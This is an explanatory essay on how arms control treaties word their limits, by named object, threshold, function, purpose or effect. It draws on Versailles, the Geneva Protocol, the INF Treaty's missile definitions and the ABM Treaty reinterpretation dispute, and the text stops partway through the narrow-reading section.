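# Technology-neutral and technology-specific wording in arms limits

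## What it means to limit a weapon by name, number, purpose or effect

In arms control, states agree to restrict the weapons they hold, build, test or use. Every agreement must describe what it restricts, and drafters can do this in two broad ways. Technology-specific wording covers named weapons, parts or measured characteristics, such as submarines or guns above a certain range. Technology-neutral wording covers anything with a stated function, purpose or effect, whatever technology it uses, so in principle it covers weapons nobody has invented yet. Anyone drafting a limit on artificial intelligence systems faces the same choice. Much of the folklore about this choice comes from two texts from the years after the First World War, one mostly specific and one mostly neutral.

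### Versailles: guns, ships and rockets

Part V of the Treaty of Versailles, the 1919 peace between Germany and the Allied powers, is highly technology-specific. The clauses in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) limited the German army to 100,000 men and fixed its quantities of guns, mortars, rifles and ammunition in annexed tables. Germany could keep 1,500 rounds for each fortress gun of up to 10.5 centimetres and 500 for each larger one. The tables even specified one carrier pigeon section in each infantry division's signal detachment. At sea, according to the text and notes in the US State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, Germany could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats in commission. A replacement armoured ship could not exceed 10,000 tons. Germany could not have any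 submarines, even commercial ones.

In June 1928 Germany laid down the first of its "pocket battleships", designed under a 10,000-ton cap. A welded hull and other weight savings let the designers add armour and guns until the ship's striking power was, by the US State Department's account, comparable to a battleship's. The finished ships were somewhat heavier than the cap allowed. The Allies had used tonnage as a stand-in for fighting strength, and better engineering made it a less reliable measure.

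The Treaty of Versailles does not mention rockets. This is its more famous gap, but the usual account of how it led Germany to develop them is at best half right. The US Army historian Lawrence Kaplan gives that account in PBS's *Lawrence Kaplan, Military Historian*. He says the treaty took away Germany's heavy artillery, so army leaders looked for weapons that would add firepower without breaking it, and settled on rockets. That work led to the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944. But in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), Michael Neufeld, a Smithsonian curator and historian of the German rocket programme, calls the omission "unimportant" and the contrary belief "entrenched mythology".

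The evidence mostly favours Neufeld. The treaty's cap on guns did matter. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, part of the British official history on ibiblio, records that the army's Ordnance Branch hoped rockets would relieve the artillery shortage the treaty had created. There is less evidence that the missing word mattered. Colonel Karl Becker, who ran the army's ballistics section, recommended long-range rockets "in the first place as gas weapons". Article 171 forbade Germany to make poison gas or the equipment for using it, so he was probably not looking for a lawful weapon. By late 1928 the army was also secretly stockpiling arms and training men beyond the treaty's limits. Article 168 ordered the closure of every unapproved establishment for the design of "any war material whatever", which on a plain reading covered an army rocket workshop.

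The dates also suggest that Germany did not plan the V-2 to get around the Treaty of Versailles. In December 1934 the army's team launched two test rockets that climbed nearly a mile and a half. Its leader, Walter Dornberger, drew up the plan for what became the V-2 only in 1936. Germany had openly brought back conscription and begun to build an air force a year earlier, so it no longer needed a loophole.

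The drafters of 1919 were not careless in leaving out rockets. Military rocketry had barely advanced for more than a generation, and German arms makers had tested a Swedish rocket a few years before the war and preferred ordinary mortars. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a weapon escapes limits because a treaty doesn't name it, but better evidence that capping one weapon makes its substitutes more valuable.

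The Allies named rockets the next time, in the 1947 peace treaty with Italy. It barred Italy from possessing, building or experimenting with "any self-propelled or guided missiles" (FCDO 1948). The same article banned torpedoes "capable of being manned", which Italian frogmen had used to cripple British battleships in 1941. An annex defining war material listed rocket projectors and launching gear for missiles (National Library of New Zealand). These were weapons from the war that had just ended. A 1946 conference paper in the US State Department's records contains a proposal to look further ahead and forbid research on the military use of nuclear energy, but the final article's nuclear ban covered only "any atomic weapon".

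### Geneva: "all analogous liquids, materials or devices"

The Treaty of Versailles used general wording as well as lists. Article 171 covered poisonous gases "and all analogous liquids, materials or devices", and tanks "and all similar constructions suitable for use in war". The phrase about gas remained in use longer than the rest of Part V. Negotiators at Washington put it into a 1922 treaty, which never took effect because France objected to it for reasons unrelated to gas. Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015) recounts that five Central American states adapted the phrase for a 1923 convention. The Geneva Protocol of June 1925, a short agreement against the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, refers to earlier bans, and an introductory note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu counts Article 171 among them.

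The Protocol lists no chemicals. Its preamble describes the banned weapons and, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), defines a chemical weapon as people understood the term at the time. This worked well for new poisons. German chemists made the first nerve agents in the late 1930s, and governments have treated them as covered without changing the text.

States disagreed about whether the Geneva Protocol covered milder chemicals. US forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1966 Hungary charged at the United Nations that the Protocol prohibited both. The United States replied that the Protocol did not apply to nontoxic gases and herbicides. According to NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the General Assembly passed a resolution that called for strict observance of the Protocol's "principles and objectives", which did not settle the dispute. In December 1969 the Assembly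 declared, by 80 votes to 3 with 36 abstentions, that the rule embodied in the Protocol covered any chemical that a state might use in international armed conflict for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. Some delegations objected to the procedure. One is recorded in the UN committee record as saying that the Assembly had no competence to interpret an existing treaty, and as suggesting a supplementary agreement.

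The argument then moved to Washington, because the United States had signed the Protocol in 1925 but never ratified it. Bunn, in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, asked whether its principles had become so widely accepted that they bound the country anyway, and urged the Senate to approve it. Senators disagreed about what it covered. According to the US State Department's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, Gaylord Nelson wanted a formal understanding that it included herbicides, while Hubert Humphrey wanted the Senate to endorse a broad reading on condition of reciprocity. Edward Brooke proposed sending the question to the International Court of Justice. The United States ratified the Protocol in 1975 but kept its narrow reading, which excluded herbicides and tear gas. President Ford gave up most wartime uses of both as a matter of national policy, which a later president could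 in principle reverse.

### Six ways to word a limit

These examples include most of the forms a limit can take. The table lists six forms and the question that decides whether each applies.

| Form of wording | What decides whether it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named object | Is this one of the listed things? | Versailles (1919) forbade Germany to build or acquire submarines |
| Numerical threshold | What does the measurement show? | The INF Treaty (1987) eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
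| Function | What does the thing do? | The ABM Treaty (1972) limited systems "to counter strategic ballistic missiles" |
| Purpose | What does its owner want it for? | The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) bans germs and toxins except for peaceful purposes |
| Effect | How large or severe was the result? | The Environmental Modification Convention (1977) bans hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects |
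| Undefined term | What do the parties take the word to mean? | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) bars most states from acquiring any "nuclear explosive device", with no definition |

A limit is technology-specific if it names an object or sets a threshold, and technology-neutral if it is defined by function, purpose or effect. A limit that relies on an undefined term can be either, depending on how broadly the parties come to interpret the term.

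Function and purpose are easy to confuse, but dual-use items, which have both peaceful and military uses, show the difference. A culture of anthrax bacteria is the same organism in a vaccine laboratory and in a weapons plant, so only a test of purpose can distinguish the two cases. Lawyers call a rule that applies such a test to a whole class of materials a general purpose criterion.

Most treaties mix the forms. The 1947 treaty with Italy named missiles, set a threshold for guns (a range of over 30 kilometres), and forbade aircraft "designed primarily as bombers". It also limited the army's armament by purpose, to internal tasks, local defence of the frontiers and anti-aircraft defence. Article 53 went further and forbade Italy any war material "different in type from, or exceeding in quantity," what its permitted forces required. A list of banned weapons leaves anything not listed lawful,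 but under Article 53 a new invention was forbidden by default unless Italy could connect it with a force the treaty allowed. Victors can impose such a sweeping rule on a defeated country, but equal powers have rarely accepted one from each other.

### Durability, clarity and enforceability

A limit is durable if its wording still binds when technology changes. This is separate from whether the treaty survives politically. The ban on German submarines was durable in this sense, since a submarine of 1935 was as plainly a submarine as one of 1919. It ended because Britain agreed in June 1935 to let Germany build submarines up to 45 per cent of the British tonnage. The 10,000-ton cap was less durable, because a ton of warship could carry more fighting power every year.

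A limit is clear if the parties interpret it the same way. Numerical limits are usually clear, though even a ton needs a definition, and the naval powers wrote rules for measuring displacement into their 1930 treaty. The Geneva Protocol clearly covered mustard gas, but whether it covered tear gas was disputed. General wording often covers some weapons clearly and leaves others in dispute, so its clarity depends a good deal on which weapons states want to use.

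A limit is enforceable if other states can observe a breach and show that it is one. They must establish both what happened and whether the limit covers it. The United States did not hide its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, so the dispute was over whether these counted as prohibited weapons. For the pocket battleships, everyone knew what 10,000 tons meant, and the main difficulty for outsiders was weighing the ships.

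Wording that does better on one of these tests often does worse on another. Legal theorists call this the choice between rules, which settle the answer in advance, and standards, which leave it for later judgment.

### How states decide what a treaty means

No court ever ruled on tear gas under the Protocol, and few arms control disputes reach court. Governments argue them out among themselves, using rules of interpretation that nearly all of them accept. These rules are in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The Convention itself does not apply to agreements made before it came into force in 1980, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. However, international courts treat the two articles as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the Convention.

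Under the general rule in Article 31, an interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith, giving them their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreement that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also takes into account later agreements about what the treaty means, other relevant rules of international law, and later practice in applying the treaty if it establishes that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one.

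Article 32 then allows an interpreter to use supplementary means, above all the cables, drafts and notes that show what negotiators proposed and accepted. The interpreter may use this negotiating record to confirm a meaning already reached, but may use it to determine the meaning only where the general rule leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

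These rules of interpretation leave open whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans tear gas. The English text bans "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and on the ordinary meaning of those words tear gas is surely another gas. But the equally authentic French text has *similaires* instead of "other", and a gas that merely irritates is arguably not similar to one that suffocates. The treaty's object and purpose, a universal ban, favours the broad reading, although a government could answer that the drafters meant to outlaw the poison gases used on the Western Front and did not object to a gas used by police.

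Later practice does not settle whether the 1925 Geneva Protocol covers tear gas. In 1930 Britain stated that it did, and France agreed. In 1970 Britain announced that CS, a newer tear gas, was not covered. The 80 votes for a broad reading in the UN General Assembly in 1969 were strong evidence of what most governments thought, but a majority vote is not an agreement among the Protocol's parties. The Protocol's wording came through the 1922 Washington treaty from the Treaty of Versailles, whose drafters were disarming one defeated enemy and had little reason to worry about borderline cases.

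Herbicides are even harder to classify. A sprayed defoliant is a liquid, but the text requires an "analogous" liquid without specifying in what respect. If the likeness lies in spreading a toxic chemical as a weapon, the ban covers herbicides, but if it lies in harm to the human body, the ban probably doesn't cover a chemical that a state uses only to strip leaves. Any clause that extends a ban to "similar" or "analogous" things leaves the same uncertainty unless the drafters state the basis of comparison.

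### Why amendment is slow

Parties to a treaty can amend its wording, and the Vienna Convention provides a default procedure for treaties with many members. Every party must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may join the negotiation. The amendment binds only the states that accept it, so the old and new versions can both remain in force for years between different pairs of countries. Each government must usually also ratify the change, which may require a vote in its legislature. A state that benefits from a gap in the wording has little reason to help close it. The parties to the Geneva Protocol never amended it to address tear gas, but dealt with the issue in a new treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which forbids riot control agents as a method of warfare.

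Amendment can be quick when few states are involved and all of them want more freedom. The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons. In 1938 the United States, Britain and France concluded that Japan, which had not joined the treaty, was building larger ones. On 31 March the United States gave notice under an "escalation" clause, which let a party depart from the limits as far as it judged necessary for its national security. By 30 June the three governments had signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Britain also had to sign matching protocols with Germany, the Soviet Union and Poland. Tightening a limit is harder, because at least one state has to give something up.

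A treaty can also let a standing body revise its limits. Under Versailles, once Germany had joined the League of Nations, the armament limits in the treaty's tables would stay in force until the League's Council modified them. The 1947 treaty gave a similar role to the United Nations Security Council, acting by agreement with Italy. Neither body was designed to act quickly. The League Council generally needed unanimity, and any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions. Britain and Germany nullified the Versailles naval clauses between themselves by an agreement in June 1935, without waiting for a general revision. The clauses technically remained in force for the other parties to the peace.

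## The INF Treaty: a ban defined by missile type and range

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty grew out of a dispute over one weapon, the Soviet SS-20. This mobile missile carried three warheads and had a range of about 5,000 kilometres, enough to reach Western Europe from well inside the Soviet Union. The United States responded by deploying Pershing II ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe from 1983.

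The Soviet Union and the United States were initially far apart on what to limit. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the Soviet Union first proposed a combined ceiling of 300 on "medium-range" missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft, counting British and French forces on the Western side. The United States wanted to limit only American and Soviet systems, and to limit them worldwide. A regional limit would have done little to restrict missiles that could move quickly from Asia to Europe. Negotiators added missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres to the ban only in 1987. The American side had worried about these missiles because they could hit many of the same targets as the longer-range ones.

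### What made a missile illegal

The treaty defined the banned missiles by a general description and a list of existing types. Article II described a ballistic missile by its trajectory, and a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Either kind was banned if it was a ground-launched "weapon-delivery vehicle" with a range within the limits. Article III listed the existing types: the American Pershing II, Pershing IA and BGM-109G cruise missile, and the Soviet SS-20, SS-4, SS-5, SS-12 and SS-23.

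The list of named missiles mattered because range is hard to define. The treaty measured an unlisted ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it. For an unlisted cruise missile, it used the distance the missile could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", whether or not anyone had flown it that far. According to NTI's *INF Treaty*, Soviet critics later complained that the SS-23 had never flown 500 kilometres in a test and that their government had given it up at American insistence. If they were right about the tests, the general rule would not have covered the SS-23, and the treaty banned it only because the list named it.

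The ballistic missile rule also left a gap at the upper limit. Russia began testing the RS-26 in 2011, and its design looked much like that of the SS-20. In 2012 Russia flew one about 5,800 kilometres, and it later tested the missile at around 2,000. Under the treaty's wording, the longer flight clearly made the RS-26 an intercontinental missile even if Russia meant to aim it at Europe, a result the drafters would hardly have wanted.

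Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, told the House Armed Services Committee (2014) that the INF Treaty did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional missiles. A ban on nuclear missiles alone would have required inspectors to check each missile's warhead, and a government could have swapped the warheads after the inspectors left.

### Counting and inspecting

Because the treaty covered named types of missile, the two governments could exchange an inventory. They listed their missiles base by base, with map coordinates, dimensions and weights. The lists included nine SS-20s at Postavy in Belarus and 40 Pershing IIs at Neu Ulm in West Germany, and totaled roughly 2,600 missiles. Inspectors then checked the figures on site and could weigh and measure a randomly chosen example of each item.

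If a party stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the treaty counted the longest stage as a whole missile. It counted a cruise missile's airframe the same way. If one missile of a type fell within the banned ranges, the treaty treated every missile of that type as falling within them, so inspectors did not have to test each one. The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles in all, including 654 SS-20s, the last of them in May 1991. The cover photograph of *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) shows an American and a Soviet team chief signing the inspection report for that last SS-20.

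A total ban made later checking easier too. After the deadline, a single SS-20 anywhere would have been a violation, so neither side had to keep counting the other's missiles. But a banned missile could be hard to tell from a legal one. The Soviet Union was still building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a stage that looked like one of the SS-20's, at the Votkinsk plant where it had assembled SS-20s. The treaty let American inspectors watch the plant's exits continuously for up to 13 years. They could also look inside a limited number of launch canisters each year. A negotiator recalls in ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) that this was to make sure each held "a 25 and not a 20". Each side could also make up to 185 short-notice inspections of declared and formerly declared sites over those 13 years.

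Inspectors had to know what to look for. They had drawings and measurements for the missiles of 1987, but nothing comparable for any missile designed later.

### The "futuristic weapons" dispute

The treaty's least specific term, "weapon-delivery vehicle", caused trouble before the treaty came into force because Article II used it without defining it. An ordinary missile delivers a warhead to its target, but a cruise missile carrying a laser or a microwave generator might damage a target from a distance without delivering anything to it. It was unclear whether the treaty would ban such a missile.

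In spring 1988 Democratic senators wanted that question settled before they voted on the treaty. The Reagan administration had recently claimed that the secret negotiating record of the 1972 ABM Treaty allowed it to reinterpret limits the Senate had approved, and the senators did not want a repeat. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, insisted on a side agreement, signed by both governments, that the ban covered new intermediate-range weapons using "futuristic" technologies. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Senate Democrats Want 4 INF Pact Issues Clarified Before Ratification Vote* reported that the majority leader had put off the debate until at least 11 May. The missing definition was one of four unsettled points, and others concerned inspections and how the United States would detect futuristic weapons.

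On 12 May the chief negotiators, Max Kampelman and Viktor Karpov, signed an exchange of notes in Geneva. The Harvard Crimson's *Schultz, Soviet Agree on Verification* described the exchange as an attempt to persuade Nunn and other critics. The American note defined a weapon as "any warhead, mechanism or device" designed to damage or destroy a target. It applied the ban to missiles in the treaty's range that either side had tested or deployed to carry weapons "based on either current or future technologies". It still exempted interceptors for use against objects above the earth's surface and vehicles that carried no weapon. The Soviet reply accepted the whole text.

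The Senate approved the treaty on 27 May by 93 votes to 5, with a condition about how later presidents could interpret it. It also required the president to obtain Soviet agreement that the notes had the same force as the treaty, and the Soviets agreed within days in a further exchange in Moscow. The clarification had taken about a month from the first ministerial discussions, which was unusually fast. There were only two parties, both wanted the treaty in force before a summit at the end of May, and neither yet had a missile of the disputed kind to protect.

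The notes made the ban neutral about payloads but left it specific about the vehicle and where it was launched from. In 2012 the US Air Force and Boeing tested a cruise missile that used microwaves to disable computers, the sort of weapon the senators had imagined. The treaty did not apply to it because it was air-launched. A ground-launched version with a range of 1,000 kilometres would have been illegal, and after the 1988 notes nobody could seriously have argued otherwise.

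### Drones, target missiles and the Mk-41

In July 2014, the United States formally accused Russia of violating the treaty. Russia responded with accusations of its own, three of which concerned what the ban's definition covered.

The first concerned armed drones, on which Russia had a better textual case than American officials tended to admit. A Reaper, the US Air Force's main armed drone, is unmanned and self-propelled, flies by aerodynamic lift, takes off from the ground and can travel well over 500 kilometres. This matches the treaty's description of a cruise missile almost word for word. The 1988 notes arguably strengthened Russia's case, since they covered vehicles that carry a weapon as well as vehicles used as one. In this respect, a drone that fires a missile and flies home is similar to a cruise missile that fires a laser.

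The United States answered that a drone is a reusable aircraft, not a missile. The treaty's text partly supports this, since it measures a cruise missile's range from the point of launch "to the point of impact", which makes little sense for a vehicle meant to land. The negotiators also clearly had one-way weapons in mind, and a literal reading would have banned the armed drones that Russia was itself developing. The American reading is probably the better one, but it relies on context and purpose to narrow broad wording. Neither side disputed what a Reaper could do, only whether the treaty's wording covered it. A sentence excluding aircraft designed to return would have settled the question.

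Russia's complaint about target missiles was weaker. The United States tested its missile defences against rockets that imitated intermediate-range missiles. Article VII allowed such booster rockets only if they used existing types of stage, differed from the banned missiles, served only to test other objects, and flew from fixed launchers at declared sites. Each side could have up to 35 of these launchers. Russia objected that the tests gave the United States practice with a class of missile it had promised to give up. That may well have been true, but the parties had accepted the risk when they wrote the exception. They had also exempted the launch sites from inspection, so Russia could not check on site whether the conditions were being met.

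The Mk-41 launcher was harder to classify. On American warships, its vertical tubes can fire both defensive interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States installed a version on land in Romania as part of Aegis Ashore, a missile defence site that became operational in May 2016. The treaty banned ground-launched cruise missiles and their launchers, and Russia argued that a launcher that could fire Tomahawks at sea could also fire them on land. The United States replied that it had never tested the system with a ground-launched cruise missile and that the Romanian site lacked the software and equipment to fire Tomahawks.

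Article II defined the banned item as a launcher "for launching" such a missile. Russia took those words to cover any launcher that could launch one, while the United States took them to cover only launchers built and tested to do so. Article VII favours the American reading, because it classified launchers by what they had contained, launched or been tested with. But it also extended that classification to all launchers "of that type", and the treaty had no general test for whether two launchers were of the same type. The two countries also disputed the facts, since Russia could not inspect the Romanian site to see what equipment was missing.

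On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States launched a cruise missile from a land-based Mk-41 launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the launcher was not the same as the system in Romania. The test showed that Russia's concern about the launcher had a technical basis, though it did not prove that the Romanian site had broken the treaty.

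The treaty did not define "ground-launched." Breaking Defense (2018) reported a suggestion that the US Army might fire longer-range missiles from a barge, so that they would count as launched from water. The missiles would then have lost the main advantage of being based on land, where they can be hidden in forests and tunnels. The ban had always allowed ships and aircraft to carry equivalent missiles, and the US Navy kept its Tomahawks while the Air Force destroyed the BGM-109G, a land-based version of the same weapon.

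### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it publicly identified in 2017 as the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2016) quotes the US finding that the missile's range was within the banned limits, which made all missiles of its type and all launchers of the type used to fire it illegal. Russia said for years that it did not know which missile the Americans meant. In January 2019 it displayed a launcher and a missile canister to foreign military attachés near Moscow and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres.

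Both governments agreed that the treaty allowed a ground-launched cruise missile with a range of 480 kilometres and banned one with a range of 1,000. In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, had said that Russia first flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile at shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed tests from fixed launchers on land, but only for missiles not intended for ground-based use. If Coats was right, Russia had used that exception to hide a clear violation.

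The United States kept its intelligence secret, and Russia's display could not settle the matter because observers could not tell from a canister how much fuel the missile carried or how far it would fly. The treaty's on-site inspection rights had expired in 2001, and they had covered declared sites and were meant mainly for missiles already on the list. The Special Verification Commission, set up to handle compliance questions, met in December 2017 but had no power to impose a finding on either side. NATO's members backed the American charge, which was more likely than not correct, but the public evidence does not prove it.

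The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and left the treaty on 2 August, giving the 9M729 as its reason. Russia declared the treaty terminated the same day. American officials were also thinking of China's growing missile force, which the treaty had never limited. The treaty's wording had little to do with its collapse. Russia could use the unclear parts of the definition to make counter-accusations and could claim a range just below the limit for its missile, but tighter definitions of drones and launchers would not have shown how far the 9M729 could fly.

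## The ABM Treaty: did it cover lasers and other future defences?

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty on 26 May 1972 to limit defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Each feared that an extensive defence on one side would push the other to build more missiles. The treaty also rested on a theory of deterrence, which *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) explains. Under this theory, neither country would strike first while exposed to retaliation, so an effective defence could make nuclear war more likely. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Because it had no expiry date, the question of whether it covered defences not yet built in 1972 would eventually arise.

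The question became urgent after March 1983, when President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences that might include lasers and particle beams in space. In October 1985 his administration declared that the ABM Treaty let the United States develop and test such weapons in space. Senators had this reinterpretation in mind when they insisted on clarifying the INF Treaty in 1988.

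### The text of 1972

Article II defined an ABM system as "a system to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". These words alone define a system by its function, and a laser that destroyed warheads would plainly meet the definition. But after a comma, the sentence continued with "currently consisting of" and listed three things the treaty called components: ABM interceptor missiles, ABM launchers and ABM radars. In the systems of 1972, a radar tracked the incoming warhead and a launcher fired an interceptor, which flew close to the warhead and exploded. The definition joined technology-neutral wording to a technology-specific list, and the later dispute was about which of the two determined its meaning.

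Article III banned the deployment of ABM systems except at two sites in each country, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Article IV exempted systems used for development or testing at agreed test ranges, which in 1972 were White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. Article V forbade the parties to develop, test or deploy ABM systems or components that were "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based". So a country could develop and test a fixed land-based system even if it could not deploy it, but it could only do research on the kinds listed in Article V, as the treaty did not mention research.

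On the day of signature the heads of the two delegations also initialled seven agreed statements, whose text is in *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). Statement D is the one that deals with new technology. It is a single long sentence, and nearly every clause of it later mattered:

- It begins with a purpose, which is to make sure that the parties keep their promise in Article III not to deploy anything beyond the permitted sites.
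- It then describes the event that would bring it into play. This is the creation "in the future" of "ABM systems based on other physical principles".
- Such systems would include "components capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars.
- If that happened, "specific limitations on such systems and their components would be subject to discussion" under Article XIII and agreement under Article XIV.

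Article XIII set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately to discuss problems with the treaty, and Article XIV covered amendments. Statement D mentions deploying and creating future systems, but not developing or testing them. It also does not explain what the physical principles must be "other" than.

### How the negotiators arrived at these words

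The White House set the American position in National Security Decision Memorandum 127, a directive of 12 August 1971. According to Harbour (1989), in *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*, it told the delegation to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying future mobile systems. Both countries would be allowed to develop and test new kinds of fixed system, because land-based lasers then looked promising, but neither could deploy one without amending the treaty. The White House also told the negotiators not to advertise the loophole they were trying to create for fixed lasers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were adamant about keeping that option, according to Irish (1986) in *SDI and the ABM Treaty*.

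The delegation put all of this into one draft article. The first paragraph banned mobile systems, including "other devices to perform the functions of" interceptors, launchers and radars. The second banned deploying any system that used such devices, even a fixed one on land.

The Soviet delegation was willing to discuss mobile systems separately. In early September it offered a ban on mobile land-based, air-based and space-based "ABM systems or their components", without the phrase about other devices. On 15 September Viktor Karpov, who later signed the INF notes on futuristic weapons, told the Americans that the Soviet wording made the phrase unnecessary. An American asked what the Soviet text covered, and Karpov agreed that it meant "any type of present or future components". The Americans then dropped their phrase, and the Soviet wording became the basis for Article V.

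This exchange is the most important piece of the negotiating record, but it took place in a working group whose results both governments could still reject. The Soviet delegation also kept resisting limits on future systems through the autumn. Its draft of Article II defined an ABM system only by listing the three components, while the American draft defined it by function.

In December the Americans proposed joining the two drafts with "currently consisting of", and the Soviet side soon dropped its objections. Accounts differ on why. John Rhinelander, the US delegation's legal adviser, said the Americans wanted the phrase to show that the treaty was not limited to existing technology. Irish found this hard to believe, since the functional definition alone would have shown it more clearly. Harbour's explanation is more convincing. Soviet negotiators worried that a purely functional definition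 might catch their anti-aircraft missiles and radars, and the list reassured them because it left out air defences. According to findings by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which McConnell (1987) put on record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, the Soviet side accepted the phrase only after the Americans promised to settle limits on future systems outside Article II. Such a promise would decide little, because Article V and Statement D are both outside Article II.

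New kinds of fixed system were still unresolved. The Soviet delegation did not agree to limit their deployment until February 1972, and it never accepted the "other devices" wording. Instead it proposed language that became Statement D, and the Americans added the opening clause about Article III.

Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the ABM Treaty, looked back on the problem of covering future technologies in two memoranda he wrote as Reagan's special adviser on arms control, *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (October 1985) and *Broad Interpretation* (March 1987). *Broad Interpretation* explains that the American delegation did not simply write "lasers" because it wanted to protect the treaty against technologies it did not yet understand, and so could not define the components that might use them. The delegation tried instead to ban anything capable of substituting for the listed components.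 That attempt failed, and Statement D was the compromise.

Ignorance was only part of the reason the negotiators did not name lasers. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, later told the Senate that lasers and particle beams were well-known concepts in 1972. But a clause that named lasers would not have covered later technologies, and it would have drawn attention to the American programme. Each side was also trying to learn what the other was working on while revealing as little as possible about itself, which Harbour thinks helped to muddle the written record. When Soviet negotiators asked what sort of future system the Americans had in mind, they did not get a clear answer.

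### The case for the broad reading

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on the television programme *Meet the Press* that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of defences based on new physical concepts, and prohibited only their deployment. This reading had come from the office of Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, and Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, became its main advocate. McFarlane's statement surprised many officials, including Secretary of State George Shultz. Eight days later Shultz announced a compromise, saying that the new reading was "fully justified" but that the administration would keep SDI within the old one.

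People called McFarlane's version the broad reading because it gave the United States broad permission, and the older version the narrow reading. Some writers at the time reversed the labels to describe how much the treaty banned. The two sides agreed about most of the treaty, as the table shows.

| Type of defence | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor missile based in space | No development, testing or deployment | The same |
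| Laser fixed on land | Development and testing allowed, but no deployment without an amendment | The same |
| Laser based in space | No development, testing or deployment | Development and testing allowed, but no deployment without an amendment |

Sofaer began with Article II, arguing that an ABM system had to serve the stated function and also consist of the kinds of component in use in 1972. Several other articles make sense only on that basis. Article III, for instance, describes the permitted sites in terms of interceptors, launchers and radars. The Republican staff report added an example from the second paragraph of Article V, which bans launchers that reload rapidly. A laser can fire repeatedly without reloading, so if the drafters had meant Article V to cover lasers, they would probably have dealt with rapid fire too.

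Most of the support for the broad reading came from Statement D. If "ABM system" already included lasers, then Article III already banned their deployment outside the permitted sites, Article V already banned every mobile version, and the parties did not need a separate statement saying that they must agree before deploying them. Lawyers generally assume that negotiators add clauses for a reason. Irish, a law professor, pointed out that Statement D could not be dismissed as commentary, because most of the other agreed statements created new obligations. One required the two permitted sites to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, and another barred interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead.

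The word "created" in Statement D also seemed to imply that the parties were free to develop and test new kinds of systems. The statement sets out what happens after such a system has been created, and both governments accepted that creating something could include developing and testing it. A country can hardly create a working space laser without testing it.

Soviet negotiators had repeatedly refused to put limits on future systems into the treaty's text, and the Americans never asked for an agreed statement that Article V covered them. A treaty binds each side only to what both accepted. Sofaer argued that if the Soviet Union had never accepted a ban on testing space lasers, the United States could not have enforced one against it and should not apply one to itself.

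The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed on the same day, shows why this argument deserved serious consideration. It restricted launchers for "heavy" missiles without defining the word. The American delegation said it would count as heavy any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one, but the Soviet delegation refused to agree. The Soviet Union then tested and deployed the SS-19, which fell between the two sizes. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, recounts that members of Congress felt the Nixon administration had misled them, but the United States eventually conceded that the missile broke no rule, so the American definition had not bound the Soviet Union.

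### The case for the narrow reading

Most of the American negotiators rejected the new reading, including Smith, Rhinelander and Raymond Garthoff, the delegation's executive secretary. Smith said it would make the treaty "a dead letter". Senator Sam Nunn studied the treaty's text, its approval by the Senate, later practice and finally the secret negotiating record, and also rejected the new reading.

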